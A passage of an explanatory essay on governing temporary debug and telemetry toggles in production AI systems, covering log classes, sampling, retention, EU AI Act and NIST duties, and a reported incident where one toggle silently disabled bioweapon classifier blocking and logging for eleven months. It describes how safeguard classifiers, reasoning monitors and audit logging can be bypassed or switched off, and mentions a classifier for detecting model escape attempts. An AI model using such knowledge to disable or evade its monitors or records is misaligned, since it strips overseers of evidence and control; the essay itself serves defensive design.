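# Governing temporary debug and telemetry toggles in production AI systems: expiry, rollback and audit

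## What a live AI system records, and how a toggle changes it

A production AI system is a model that real users depend on, together with the software that brings it their requests and carries out its actions. While it runs, it emits telemetry, which is data about its own behaviour, such as which requests arrived, how long each one took and what failed. Engineers use telemetry to repair and tune the system, security staff use it to trace misuse, and auditors use it to establish who did what. Recording everything would cost a great deal and fill the company's storage with private text, so operators record only a selection, which they change often. They do this with toggles, which are settings that alter a live system's behaviour or recording without anyone deploying new code. A debug or telemetry toggle is one that an engineer changes to find a fault, save money or run a test, and intends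 to change back.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on a model it hosts itself, and a customer types a request to move a Paris flight from Friday to Saturday. The request goes through steps that are ordinary in real systems.

The request first reaches a gateway, the server at the edge of the system that checks who is calling and passes traffic on. The gateway gives the request an identifier, say r-7f3a, and records the time, the customer's account and the result of the login check. On-call engineers read these records when errors rise, and the security team reads them when it suspects someone has stolen an account.

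A safeguard classifier, which is itself a model, then checks the system's inputs or outputs for dangerous content. It produces a score and a decision to allow, flag or block, and the staff who enforce the company's usage rules read the flagged cases. The classifier need not be a separate component in front of the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a probe that takes little compute checks the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. This design produces one judgement for most requests and a second for the few that it escalates.

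The model server then runs the model, which outputs a call to a tool named `find_booking`. The server records which model ran, how many tokens (word fragments) went in and came out, and why the output ended. The main readers of these records are engineers who tune speed and cost. The agent software, which lets a model act over several steps, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model then outputs a call to `change_booking`, which the agent software also runs. On its third run, the model writes a confirmation for the customer. The classifier checks the response a last time, and the gateway sends it out 3.2 seconds after the request came in.

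The system acts on the world through its tool calls. A developer will read the records of these calls to find out why the system moved the wrong flight, and an investigator will read them to find out on whose authority it did so.

### The forms that the records take

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry. Its *Observability primer* divides telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. Traces are made up of smaller units called spans. The table also includes terms for how much data an operator keeps and for how long.

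| Term | Meaning | In request r-7f3a |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A timestamped message from one component | "14:03:07 request r-7f3a accepted" |
| Log level | The rank of a log message, from Trace and Debug at the bottom to Error and Critical at the top | The message above has the level Information; a failed booking would have the level Error |
| Metric | A number aggregated over a period | The request adds one to the gateway's count for that minute |
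| Span | The record of a single unit of work, with its timing and details | `change_booking` ran for 0.4 seconds without an error |
| Trace | The linked spans of one request | Eight spans: the whole request, three model calls, two tool calls and two classifier checks |
| Sampling | Keeping the telemetry of only a fraction of events or requests | At a sampling rate of 0.1, this trace has a one in ten chance of survival |
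| Retention | The time for which a stored record exists before deletion | Under a 30-day rule, the trace is gone a month later |

(The log level Trace, confusingly, has nothing to do with a trace. It is simply the most detailed kind of log message.)

These forms provide different information. A metric can show that bookings are failing more often than they did yesterday, but not whose bookings. A log records a single event, usually without the context that led to it, so OpenTelemetry recommends tying logs to spans. Log levels let operators choose how much to keep. Microsoft's *Log sampling in .NET*, a guide for .NET programmers, assumes that operators normally disable Trace and Debug messages in production. It recommends sampling Information messages and advises against sampling Error and Critical ones.

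OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development, covers the spans of model calls and tool calls. For a model call, it requires the operation type and provider name, plus the error type if the call failed. It recommends recording token counts, the reason the model stopped and the name of the model that responded. Prompts, including what the customer wrote, are opt-in, as are outputs, the developer's standing instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Software that follows the conventions should leave all of these out until somebody turns them on. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage cost, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. For busy production systems, it recommends keeping content in a separate store with its own access controls and leaving only a reference on the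 span.

Because of this default, the trace for r-7f3a shows that `change_booking` ran and succeeded, but not which booking it changed or to what date. An engineer investigating a customer's complaint will want those arguments, and the quickest way to record them for the next complaint is to turn on a toggle.

Retention periods vary by record, even within one company. A business that buys access to a model instead of hosting one also leaves records with the provider. According to OpenAI's data documentation for developers, the company keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. It also stores "application state", the data that a feature needs in order to work, and keeps some of this until the customer deletes it. Anthropic keeps the text of consumer chats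 that its safety systems flag for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so a score can remain on file five years after the text is deleted.

Business customers can arrange zero data retention with Anthropic. Under those terms, described in *API and data retention*, the company stores no customer data after returning a response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It may still keep a flagged session for up to two years.

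### How a new value reaches thousands of servers

At its simplest, a toggle is a named value that the code checks before it chooses a path. If `record_arguments` is on, for example, the code attaches the arguments to the span, and otherwise it leaves them off. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams (2022), in *An Extended Model of Software Configuration*, compare feature toggles with configuration options, which can also be numbers such as a buffer size. They say the line between the two is blurred, because practitioners in an earlier interview study treated either one as a special case of the other. The distinction does not matter for telemetry, where "toggle" covers both, because a sampling rate that drops from 1 to 0.01 takes effect in the same way as a switch that goes from on to off.

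arc42, a documentation project for software architects, sets out what happens at run time. A request arrives, and the application looks up the toggle by name in a toggle store. If the toggle has a limited scope, meaning that it affects only certain users, servers or models, the application passes along the facts that decide whether this request falls inside it. The code then follows one branch or the other. An operator who changes the value in the store changes the branch, and the program itself stays as it was.

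A remote lookup on every request would be slow, so servers hold local copies of the values. Refreshing thousands of copies at once is difficult. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, reports that many organisations keep the values in a central store, often a database that the application already uses. He considers stores built specially for configuration a better fit, because they run as a cluster that automatically notifies every connected machine of a change. Facebook (now Meta) built a peer-to-peer system in which one distributor serves around 40,000 subscribers. If each server is one subscriber, 25 distributors are enough for a million servers. Smaller operators don't need such systems. A .NET program can reread its configuration file while it runs. In an example from Microsoft, editing one number in the file makes the program discard about 99 of every 100 Information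 messages, without a restart.

@Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a conference write-up by a Meta engineer, describes thousands of employees regularly making edits that reach more than a million servers within seconds. At Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, a new setting reaches 90% of servers within seconds, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). The servers do not all switch at the same instant, and arc42 warns that one request can be processed under both the old value and the new one. In r-7f3a, the span for `change_booking` might include its arguments while the span for `find_booking`, a second earlier, does not.

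Code usually rolls out more slowly than configuration changes. Cloudflare sent new software first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and could reverse a release automatically if measurements went wrong. Its configuration changes skipped those steps until the end of 2025, but by May 2026 most internal ones went through the same gradual release. Meta similarly tests some configuration changes in one data centre region for about ten minutes before releasing them everywhere. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* reports that Meta makes more than 100,000 configuration changes a day, and that the share tested this way rose from about 5% to over 15% during 2024. Meta's engineers do not expect the share ever to reach 100%, because some changes, such as those to security settings, cannot wait ten minutes.

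These accounts describe general infrastructure rather than AI services, and the changes skipped an automated trial rather than review by a colleague. Such trials may also miss a bad telemetry change. @Scale lists the regional test's measurements as errors, crashes, revenue, user activity and indicators such as response size, and a toggle that stopped the recording of tool calls could leave them all unchanged.

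Hodgson prefers to keep toggle values in source control, which stores the history of a program's code, where the toggle allows it. Changes to a value then go through the same pipeline as changes to code, and anyone can look up earlier values. But he makes an exception for toggles that operators need to change quickly, and an engineer debugging a live fault will usually rely on that exception.

### Four kinds of temporary change

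To find out why bookings are slow, an engineer may lower the log threshold from Information to Debug, which records more detail. The extra messages can fill storage and slow the service further, and messages written for a test machine sometimes contain passwords or access keys.

A second kind of change records the content of customer messages, model replies or tool-call arguments. Private text then goes into a store that many engineers can read and whose retention period nobody chose with such text in mind.

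A toggle can also reduce what the system records. An operator may lower the sampling rate, raise the log threshold or shorten retention, typically to save money, and records that an investigator later needs may not exist. Reversing the toggle affects only future records, so it cannot recover the missing ones. These gaps can hide patterns as well as single events. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) observes that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. How much a gap matters depends on whether the missing records were meant for diagnosis, security or audit.

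Finally, an engineer may switch a component off, for instance bypassing the safeguard classifier to see whether it causes the delay. Dangerous requests then reach the model unchecked, and the system also stops recording the classifier's scores, which leaves less evidence for identifying those requests later.

One setting can combine several of these. An engineer who sets one server's log level to Debug and lowers the sampling rate everywhere else has made two changes with different risks, even if both are in one file and are deployed together.

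### What sets these toggles apart

Most published advice on software toggles concerns purposes other than telemetry. Hodgson sorts toggles into release, experiment, ops and permissioning toggles. Debug toggles most resemble his ops toggles, which control how a system operates and include a few permanent kill switches.

| Type | Purpose | Life of the toggle | How its use ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release toggle | Hides an unfinished feature in live code | A week or two, sometimes longer | The team deletes the toggle |
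| Experiment toggle | Splits users into groups to compare two versions | Hours or weeks | The team picks a version and deletes the toggle |
| Permissioning toggle | Gives certain users certain features | Often years | The company withdraws or generalises the feature |
| Permanent kill switch | Lets operators drop a non-vital function under heavy load | Indefinite | Operators turn the function back on |
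| Debug or telemetry toggle | Changes recording, or suspends a component, during an investigation | Often indefinite | Someone restores the earlier value |

A kill switch can exist for years, but its "off" setting should last only an afternoon. This distinction between a toggle and its value resolves an apparent disagreement between the two guides. arc42 gives ops toggles, such as kill switches, a lifespan of hours to days, while Hodgson says that a few kill switches may stay in place almost indefinitely.

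Debug and telemetry toggles work the same way. Every server has a permanent log level setting, and only a departure from the baseline, the approved and recorded configuration to which the system should return, is temporary. The standard remedies for forgotten toggles therefore only partly apply. arc42 suggests a registry that raises an alert when a toggle has existed for longer than, say, 90 days, which is a sensible way to find a release toggle that someone should have deleted. For a log level as old as the service, the same alert would fire either every day or never, so for telemetry the time limit has to run from when somebody changes the value.

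## Which records may be reduced: diagnostic, security and audit

An operator who cuts telemetry by 90% may lose nothing of value, or may lose the only trace of a break-in. It depends on which records disappear, so the operator needs to sort them into classes before anyone changes a toggle. Three classes are enough for that:

- A diagnostic signal is telemetry that people keep to find faults or measure performance. They can thin it without breaking a duty.
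- A security signal is telemetry that a detector or investigator needs in order to notice or trace misuse, an attack or a failed safeguard.
- An audit record is a complete, protected record of who or what did a given thing, when and under whose authority. An organisation keeps it as evidence.

### How to tell the classes apart

A record's class depends on who relies on it, what fails if one entry is missing, and whether a law, a contract or the organisation's own written policy requires it.

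| Question | Diagnostic signal | Security signal | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on it? | Engineers who repair and tune the service | Detectors, and staff who trace misuse | People who must judge what happened, such as auditors, regulators or the parties to a dispute |
| What fails if one entry is missing? | Very little, because similar entries carry the same information | A detector may miss an attack, or an investigator may lose the trail | Nobody can prove what happened in that case, and the set is no longer complete |
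| Does a duty require it? | No | Sometimes | Usually |

Request r-7f3a, which changed a customer's flight, produced diagnostic, security and audit records. The 0.4 seconds that `change_booking` took is a diagnostic signal, and losing it would barely change the average that engineers get from thousands of other calls. The gateway's login result is a security signal, because nobody can infer a thief's single successful login from other people's logins. The entry showing that the assistant moved the flight at the customer's request is an audit record, which the company will need if the customer later denies asking.

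Whether records may be reduced usually depends on whether the people using them can work with entries missing. Engineers study groups of events, in which one entry can stand in for another, while auditors ask about a particular event. Security staff do both, so a detector can often find a pattern with some entries missing, but the operator cannot know in advance which entries an investigator will need.

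A record should count as a security record only if a detector now runs on it or an investigation procedure requires it. If possible future usefulness were enough, every record would qualify and none could be reduced. Investigators do find unplanned uses for records, so this rule may remove data they would have needed. An operator can lower that risk by keeping diagnostic signals in full for a few days before reducing them.

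### Why log levels and file names mislead

A log level ranks how urgently an engineer should look at a message, so it doesn't reliably show whether a record is diagnostic, security or audit. Microsoft's advice to sample by level works well for finding faults, but many of the events that matter most to an investigator are successes. If an administrator successfully gives account 4471 access to every customer's bookings, the program logs the change at the Information level. A network timeout that a retry fixed a moment later may be logged as an Error. An operator who samples by level alone will keep the timeout and discard most of the records of who gained access to what.

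The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from event types instead. The examples in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US federal agencies must use, include password changes, failed logins and the use of administrative privileges. These examples cover both failures and routine successes.

The file or table that holds a record is also a poor guide to whether the record may be reduced. Pitkänen (2024), in *Is every log entry stored when using Application Insights custom logs?*, described an old web application that wrote audit-type events to the "traces" table of Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service. That table is subject to sampling. The events were audit records because of what people used them for, whichever table held them. Pitkänen knew that the service was not meant for audit and asked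 on Microsoft's support forum whether moving the events to another table would guarantee that every entry was kept. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft's query for detecting sampling did not list the other table. Pitkänen accepted the answer, but it is an inference from an omission, and an organisation that needs complete records would want an explicit guarantee.

A record can also change class without anyone editing it. Once the security team starts a detector that reads response times, those times become a security signal. If a customer disputes a booking, the debug messages for that request become potential evidence, and the operator should exempt them from routine deletion. The operator therefore has to update the classification whenever somebody adds a detector or opens an investigation.

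### Audit as evidence

Tallam (2026) makes the fullest argument for treating audit separately, in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. The paper proposes a design for controlling AI agents such as the booking assistant. A "reasoning plane" decides whether the agent may take each action, and four other planes, covering the network, identity, devices and data, carry out the decision.

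In Tallam's account, a log entry exists to help a developer during an incident. It has a loose format and appears only if the programmer chose to write it at that point in the code. An auditor may arrive much later, with access to only part of the system, and has to establish what the system did and on whose authority. Tallam concludes that audit is the production of evidence, and that tagging part of a log stream "compliance" does not make it evidence. The paper lists four properties that evidence needs:

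- It is structured by contract. Every record has the same fields, so people and programs can search and compare them.
- It is complete by construction. The system produces one record for each decision, whether or not a programmer remembered to add a log message.
- It is tamper-evident, so anyone who checks a record can detect a later alteration.
- It is reconstructible from partial records. Someone who holds only some of the records can still set limits on what the system did.

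In the paper, the record for an action *a* is *e(a)* = ⟨Π, *D(a)*, *C*, *R*, χ, μ⟩. The right-hand column below shows this record for the changed flight.

| Part | Content | For `change_booking` |
|---|---|---|
| Π | The chain of delegated authority | The customer authorised the assistant, which called the booking tool |
| *D(a)* | The decision | Allow |
| *C* | The policy clauses behind the decision | An assistant may change a booking that belongs to the customer who asked |
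| *R* | The result from each enforcing component | The identity system issued a short-lived credential; the network let the call through |
| χ | Identifiers that link related records | r-7f3a, and the record of `find_booking` |
| μ | A cryptographic seal | A signature over the other parts |

The chain Π matters because agents usually act through a service account. A record that names only that account shows that the assistant moved a flight, but not on whose behalf.

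The fourth property has a formal definition. Let *E* be all the records of a piece of work and *E′* the ones that an auditor can obtain. A function Rec(*E′*) must return a set of possible behaviour that always includes everything the system did. The set should narrow as the auditor obtains more records. Suppose the record of one tool call in r-7f3a is missing. The identifiers in the neighbouring records show that a record is missing, and that the assistant had authority to find and change this customer's bookings but not to issue refunds. The auditor can therefore conclude that the missing call was not a refund, provided the controls worked.

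This reasoning depends on being able to tell a missing record from an action that never happened, which random sampling prevents. At a sampling rate of 0.1, an absent entry could mean that the assistant did nothing or that the sampler dropped the record. Sampling therefore damages an audit record even when every surviving entry is accurate and nobody has tampered with the log.

Tallam's evidence that the design works is limited. Tallam tested it on 1,000 synthetic workflows, with the agent and the enforcing components simulated. In every one, the reconstruction included everything the workflow had done. Tallam also reports that the reconstruction never shrank as records were added, which seems inconsistent with the paper's own definition, under which added records should narrow it. Completeness also depends on the software that runs the agent. Tallam notes that such software always offers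 a point for intercepting a tool call, but seldom one for intercepting the agent's plan. An operator can therefore expect complete records of actions sooner than of plans.

Research on accountability also supports a similar position, that audit records belong in a separate class. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that the tools developers use to track models mostly serve developers' needs and often omit who approved a change and why. Their audit trail would record approvals and waivers alongside technical events, in time order and in a form that reveals tampering.

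Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for audit records with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators must find out which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, how the feature flags were set, and who authorised any emergency fixes. In many current deployments, they write, these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The record of a change to a telemetry toggle is therefore also an audit record, even if the toggle controls only diagnostic signals, because an investigator will need it to know what the system was recording at the time.

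### The objection from the single pipeline

Most organisations send audit evidence and debug messages through the same pipeline to the same store. Tallam acknowledges that the dominant practice in production AI is to treat audit as a labelled log stream. A second pipeline would cost money, need its own maintenance, and make it harder to match an audit record with the trace of the same request.

Tallam replies that the classes of record need different guarantees but can share tools. The architecture specifies what an audit record contains and when the system must produce it, and leaves storage, search and retention to the organisation's existing tools. Its linking identifiers follow the conventions of distributed tracing, so an engineer can still move from an audit record to the matching trace.

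This answers the complaint about cost, but a system can still produce a perfect audit record and send it to a pipeline that discards 99 of every 100 records. A shared pipeline is safe only if each record is labelled with its class and every component that can drop or delete records follows the label. The sampler should discard only records labelled "diagnostic", and the toggle tool should reject any setting that would let it discard others. An organisation that cannot enforce this in its shared pipeline needs a separate route for audit records.

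Keeping all security signals and audit records often takes little storage. Suppose, with invented but plausible sizes, that each request produces 48 kilobytes of diagnostic signals, 1 of security signals and 4 of audit records. A million requests a day then produce 53 gigabytes. Sampling only the diagnostic signals at a rate of 0.01 cuts this by 90%, to about 5.5 gigabytes. Sampling everything at that rate would save about 5 more gigabytes a day, but the company would lose nearly all its evidence. Audit records that include long documents or whole conversations would take more storage, so their content deserves as much thought as their completeness.

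### Hard cases

Suppose a safeguard classifier blocks requests that score 0.8 or more, and it lets through a request that scores 0.62. Engineers who tune the threshold need only the distribution of scores, which they can estimate from a sample. But an attacker who rewords a dangerous request 40 times may leave a run of scores just under the threshold, all from one account. If the security team looks for such runs, scores below the threshold are security signals. A score takes up a few bytes, so the operator can keep every score with its time and account without keeping the text of every request.

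A refused prompt raises a similar problem, because a refusal seems to need no follow-up. Product teams count refusals to see whether the model turns away too many harmless requests, and they can work from a sample. Security staff treat repeated refusals much as they treat failed logins, which NIST includes among its examples of events to log. The fact of the refusal, with its time, account and category, is therefore a security signal. The prompt itself may contain private text, and the operator can store it separately for a shorter time. Tallam's architecture records an access check's decision to stop a tool call, just as it would record an approval. It produces no audit record when the model declines in words, because it governs actions and not what a model writes.

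For an agent's tool call, the class depends partly on the field. The duration is diagnostic, but the identity of the customer, the booking and the outcome are audit material whenever the call changes something in the world. NIST's AU-3 control requires audit records to include the type, time, place, source and outcome of an event, and the identity of the people and objects involved. A span that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults does not identify the booking, so it is an inadequate audit record even if the operator keeps every span. If the company relies on `record_arguments` to record the booking, that toggle controls an audit record, and an engineer should not be free to switch it off after debugging.

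Calls that only read data are harder to classify. Tallam's design records the decision on every action, including retrieving a document. NIST is more permissive. It gives the example of a system that can log every file access but does so only in specific circumstances because of the load. `find_booking` shows one customer's travel plans, so the travel company has good reason to keep a full record of who looked at whose data, but it needs no such record for a tool that reads the public weather forecast.

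Some models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is diagnostic when a developer reads it to find out why the assistant moved the wrong flight. It becomes a security signal if a monitoring program checks it for signs of misconduct, and an operator who then keeps only a sample prevents the program from checking most requests. It is a poor audit record of why the system allowed an action, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the output. Tallam's record instead explains the decision with policy clauses, which anyone can check by applying them again. The reasoning may also repeat private details from the prompt, so a sensible default is to keep it briefly and preserve it for requests under investigation.

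A sudden rise in response times usually has an ordinary cause, such as a slow database, but it can also come from someone flooding the service with very long prompts to exhaust it. An outline of AI security controls that NIST (2026) drafted for a workshop includes detecting such denial-of-service attacks among its examples. If a detector uses the per-minute response time, that metric is a security signal, and replacing it with an hourly average may hide a ten-minute attack. The individual spans behind the metric can still be classed as diagnostic. To find out who caused the spike, investigators need the gateway's record of requests by account, which is already a security signal.

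In several of these cases, one record serves two groups of readers. The rules for the stricter class then have to apply, because sampling removes the record for both groups, whatever the operator's reason for sampling. Keeping a diagnostic record too long adds storage costs and some privacy risk, but the operator can correct that mistake by deleting the record, whereas nobody can recover evidence that the system never stored.

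Applied carelessly, this rule would turn large amounts of debug text into permanent records. To avoid this, the system can copy the customer, booking, time, authority and outcome from the `change_booking` span into a small audit record, and leave the rest to be sampled. NIST supports keeping audit records small and has an optional control that limits the personal information in them to what a privacy assessment has identified.

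### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes record-keeping duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The duties would probably apply to a program that ranks job applicants but not to a flight-booking assistant.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale by the provider (who develops the system and puts it on the market), and to monitoring by the deployer (who uses it). The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must be able to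 record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Two other articles govern retention. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An operator therefore cannot use the six-month minimum to justify storing personal data indefinitely.

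None of these duties applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and postponed their starting date from 2 August 2026, which older guides still give. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will relax some requirements for AI in products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. That could affect Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26.

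The Act does not mention debug data or sampling, and it leaves open whether debug output counts as a log that the company must keep. Article 26(6) covers logs that the system generates automatically, and a debug message fits that description. On that reading, an engineer who turns on detailed logging for an hour creates data that the company must store for six months. On a narrower reading, the duty covers only events that serve the purposes in Article 12. The narrower reading fits the law's aim better, but the text does not rule out the broader one.

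Read literally, Article 12 and the retention rules do not explicitly ban an operator from switching recording off. Article 12 requires that the system can record events, and a system with its logging toggle off still has that ability. The retention rules apply to logs that exist. But deployers must also monitor the system's operation under Article 26(5), and they could hardly do so without the relevant records. A company that relied on the literal reading would be taking a considerable legal risk.

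Technical standards may narrow these gaps. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises two drafts, ISO/IEC 24970 and EN 18229-1. The ISO/IEC draft would have systems log error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps, which engineers would call diagnostic. It would reserve long-term storage for logs that a law or regulator requires. That supports sorting records by use, since the same log could contain entries with different retention periods. Neither draft was final in June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the ISO/IEC text had reached the final-draft stage and the European one only public enquiry.

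### What NIST's AU-2 requires

NIST's control on event logging, AU-2, lets an organisation choose which events to log but requires it to explain why the selection is adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. The organisation first identifies the types of events its system can log and consults the other groups that need audit information. It then specifies which types the system will log, and how often or in what situations. It must also review the selection at intervals it sets itself.

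AU-2 fits toggles better than the AI Act does. NIST's example of file-access logging that stays off except in specific circumstances is in effect a telemetry toggle that adds records. AU-2 does not discuss temporary reductions in records, but its logic applies to them too. If the organisation has specified that it logs every failed login, an engineer who turns that logging off departs from the specification, and the written justification no longer describes the system. The organisation could try to specify a sampling rate, since AU-2 lets it define how often to log each event type, but it would then have to explain how investigators could work with, for example, one failed login in a hundred.

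NIST's event-logging control, AU-2, predates AI agents, and its examples do not include prompts, classifier scores or tool calls. NIST is preparing additions for AI systems, but the January 2026 outline for predictive AI lists AU-2 only as a candidate, without AI-specific guidance. NIST plans a separate volume on agents and expects to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. Until then, each operator has to decide which AI events to log.

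### Who may approve a reduction

Neither the AI Act nor AU-2 specifies who may approve a temporary reduction in records. But AU-2 requires consulting the groups that need the information, which suggests that the people who would lose it should decide. An engineer who samples diagnostic signals mainly makes engineering work harder, and can judge whether that is acceptable. The same engineer should not decide alone to reduce the security team's data, particularly because an attacker using an engineer's account would want to make that change.

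No company manager can waive a legal duty to keep audit records or a customer's contractual right to them. If the system cannot write an audit record, it is safer to suspend the action that requires one. The travel company would stop its assistant from changing flights and send customers to human staff until recording works again. This costs money and annoys customers, which is a good reason to require audit records only for actions that merit them.

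The table applies these principles. Where a record belongs to two classes, the stricter row applies.

| Class | May it be sampled? | May it be switched off? | May its retention be shortened? | On whose authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic signal | Yes | Yes, for a limited time | Yes | The engineer on call, within limits set by the owner of the service |
| Security signal | Only if the detectors and investigations that use it still work at the lower rate | Only if another record or detector takes its place | Only down to the period that investigations need | The security team, and never the requesting engineer alone |
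| Audit record | No | No; suspend the action if the system cannot record it | Only down to the longest minimum that any duty sets, unless data protection law requires earlier deletion | For retention, the person responsible for legal compliance; for sampling or switching off, nobody |

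## When one toggle controls more than its label says

Rules about who may reduce which records only help if people know which records a toggle affects, and engineers usually judge that from its name. Suppose the travel company has a toggle called `staff_test` that exempts employees' trial bookings from payment. An engineer who turns it on would not expect the gateway to stop storing login results for those requests, but it will if a programmer once put the payment and storage steps behind the same condition. When a toggle meant for one function also controls another in this way, the two are coupled, and a person who approves the change based on the label leaves the second effect unapproved.

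### Eleven months without a recorded flag

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in Section 4 of its *Risk Report* that a coupled toggle had weakened its protection against biological weapons for eleven months. Anthropic uses safeguard classifiers to try to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons, and first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their replies.

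The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes the missing filters to a toggle meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers flagged. In Anthropic's words, that traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so anyone who wanted to find a dangerous conversation later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

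About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model. They generated around 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted them. Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer, someone who tries to draw harmful answers out of a model. An exemption intended for internal use thus covered a large group of outsiders.

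Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could check for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming accounted for another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon.

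The scan is fairly good evidence that nobody ran a long weapons project through the platforms. It is weaker evidence about shorter misuse, because reading the flagged transcripts doesn't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The scan also came too late to block anything, and under zero data retention there would have been no transcripts to scan.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the reasoning that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The AI commentator thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that sustained interaction is more dangerous, but thinks a single exchange could help a great deal if the attacker is stuck at only one or two points.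 If so, the length of the conversations is less reassuring than what staff found when they read the 62 transcripts.

The discovery also undermined an earlier assessment. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic had rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as very low. The toggle was still on at the time, and the company now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has corrected the February rating to low. (In August it also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but that change followed incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

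### Whether the classifiers ran

Accounts of the incident differ on whether the toggle stopped the classifiers or left them running but made their verdicts useless. The Next Web supports both readings, reporting first that the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic and then that the toggle switched off blocking and logging. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with no named author, says the classifier never ran. ai.rud.is also says the toggle disabled the classifiers, along with the logging of their flags. Anthropic's quoted words establish only that no verdict reached a reviewer.

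The contractors would have noticed no difference, since nothing blocked them in either case, but the difference matters to Anthropic's engineers. A classifier that runs without effect still uses computing power and takes time on each request, so charts of its load look normal. If it does not run, its load on that platform is zero, which an engineer could notice. The repair differs too, because a classifier that runs already produces verdicts, and the system only has to store them.

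### Evaluate, act and record

Both readings are easier to follow if one separates what a classifier does from what the rest of the system does with its output. There are three functions:

- Evaluate: the classifier reads an exchange and produces a verdict.
- Act: the system does something because of the verdict, such as blocking the reply.
- Record: the system stores the verdict where reviewers and detectors can find it.

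A classifier's flag can trigger more than a refusal. In August 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a flag blocks the model's tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to stop acting on verdicts. Outside evaluators who measure how well a model can attack computer systems work with reduced safeguards, because blocking would hide what the model can do. Red-teamers on a feedback platform need to see the model's answers for the same reason. Neither group needs recording turned off. Records matter more while blocking is off, because human review is then one of the few protections left.

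Anthropic had planned for such exemptions. Its page on the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 with four layers of protection (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls decide who gets which safeguards, classifiers filter exchanges in real time, slower classifiers analyse completions in more depth, and a last layer detects and responds to successful attempts to bypass the others. Partners who needed weaker safeguards would first have to pass a check of their trustworthiness and intended use, which would compensate for the weaker filter. On the feedback platforms the filter was off, but many of the vendors doing the vetting had inadequate screening.

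### One switch or three

The following invented pseudocode shows how such a coupling can arise. It is not Anthropic's code, and it checks only the incoming request.

```
# One toggle for everything
verdict = classifier.evaluate(request)
if verdict.flagged and not request.internal_use:
    security_log.write(request.id, verdict)
    return refusal
return model.run(request)
```

The programmer added `not request.internal_use` to the condition to exempt internal users from blocking. The line that writes to the security log depends on the same condition, so those users are also exempt from logging. A reviewer could easily miss this because the edit does not touch the logging line. If the programmer had put the whole check, including the first line, behind the toggle, the classifier would not run at all, but the user would get the same answers and the log would be just as empty.

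The design has a second weakness even when the toggle is off. The log contains only flagged requests, so an empty log could mean that nobody asked for anything dangerous or that the classifier has stopped working.

Three toggles avoid both problems:

```
# One toggle for each function
verdict = NOT_EVALUATED        # counts as not flagged
if settings.evaluate:
    verdict = classifier.evaluate(request)

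blocked = settings.act and verdict.flagged

if settings.record:
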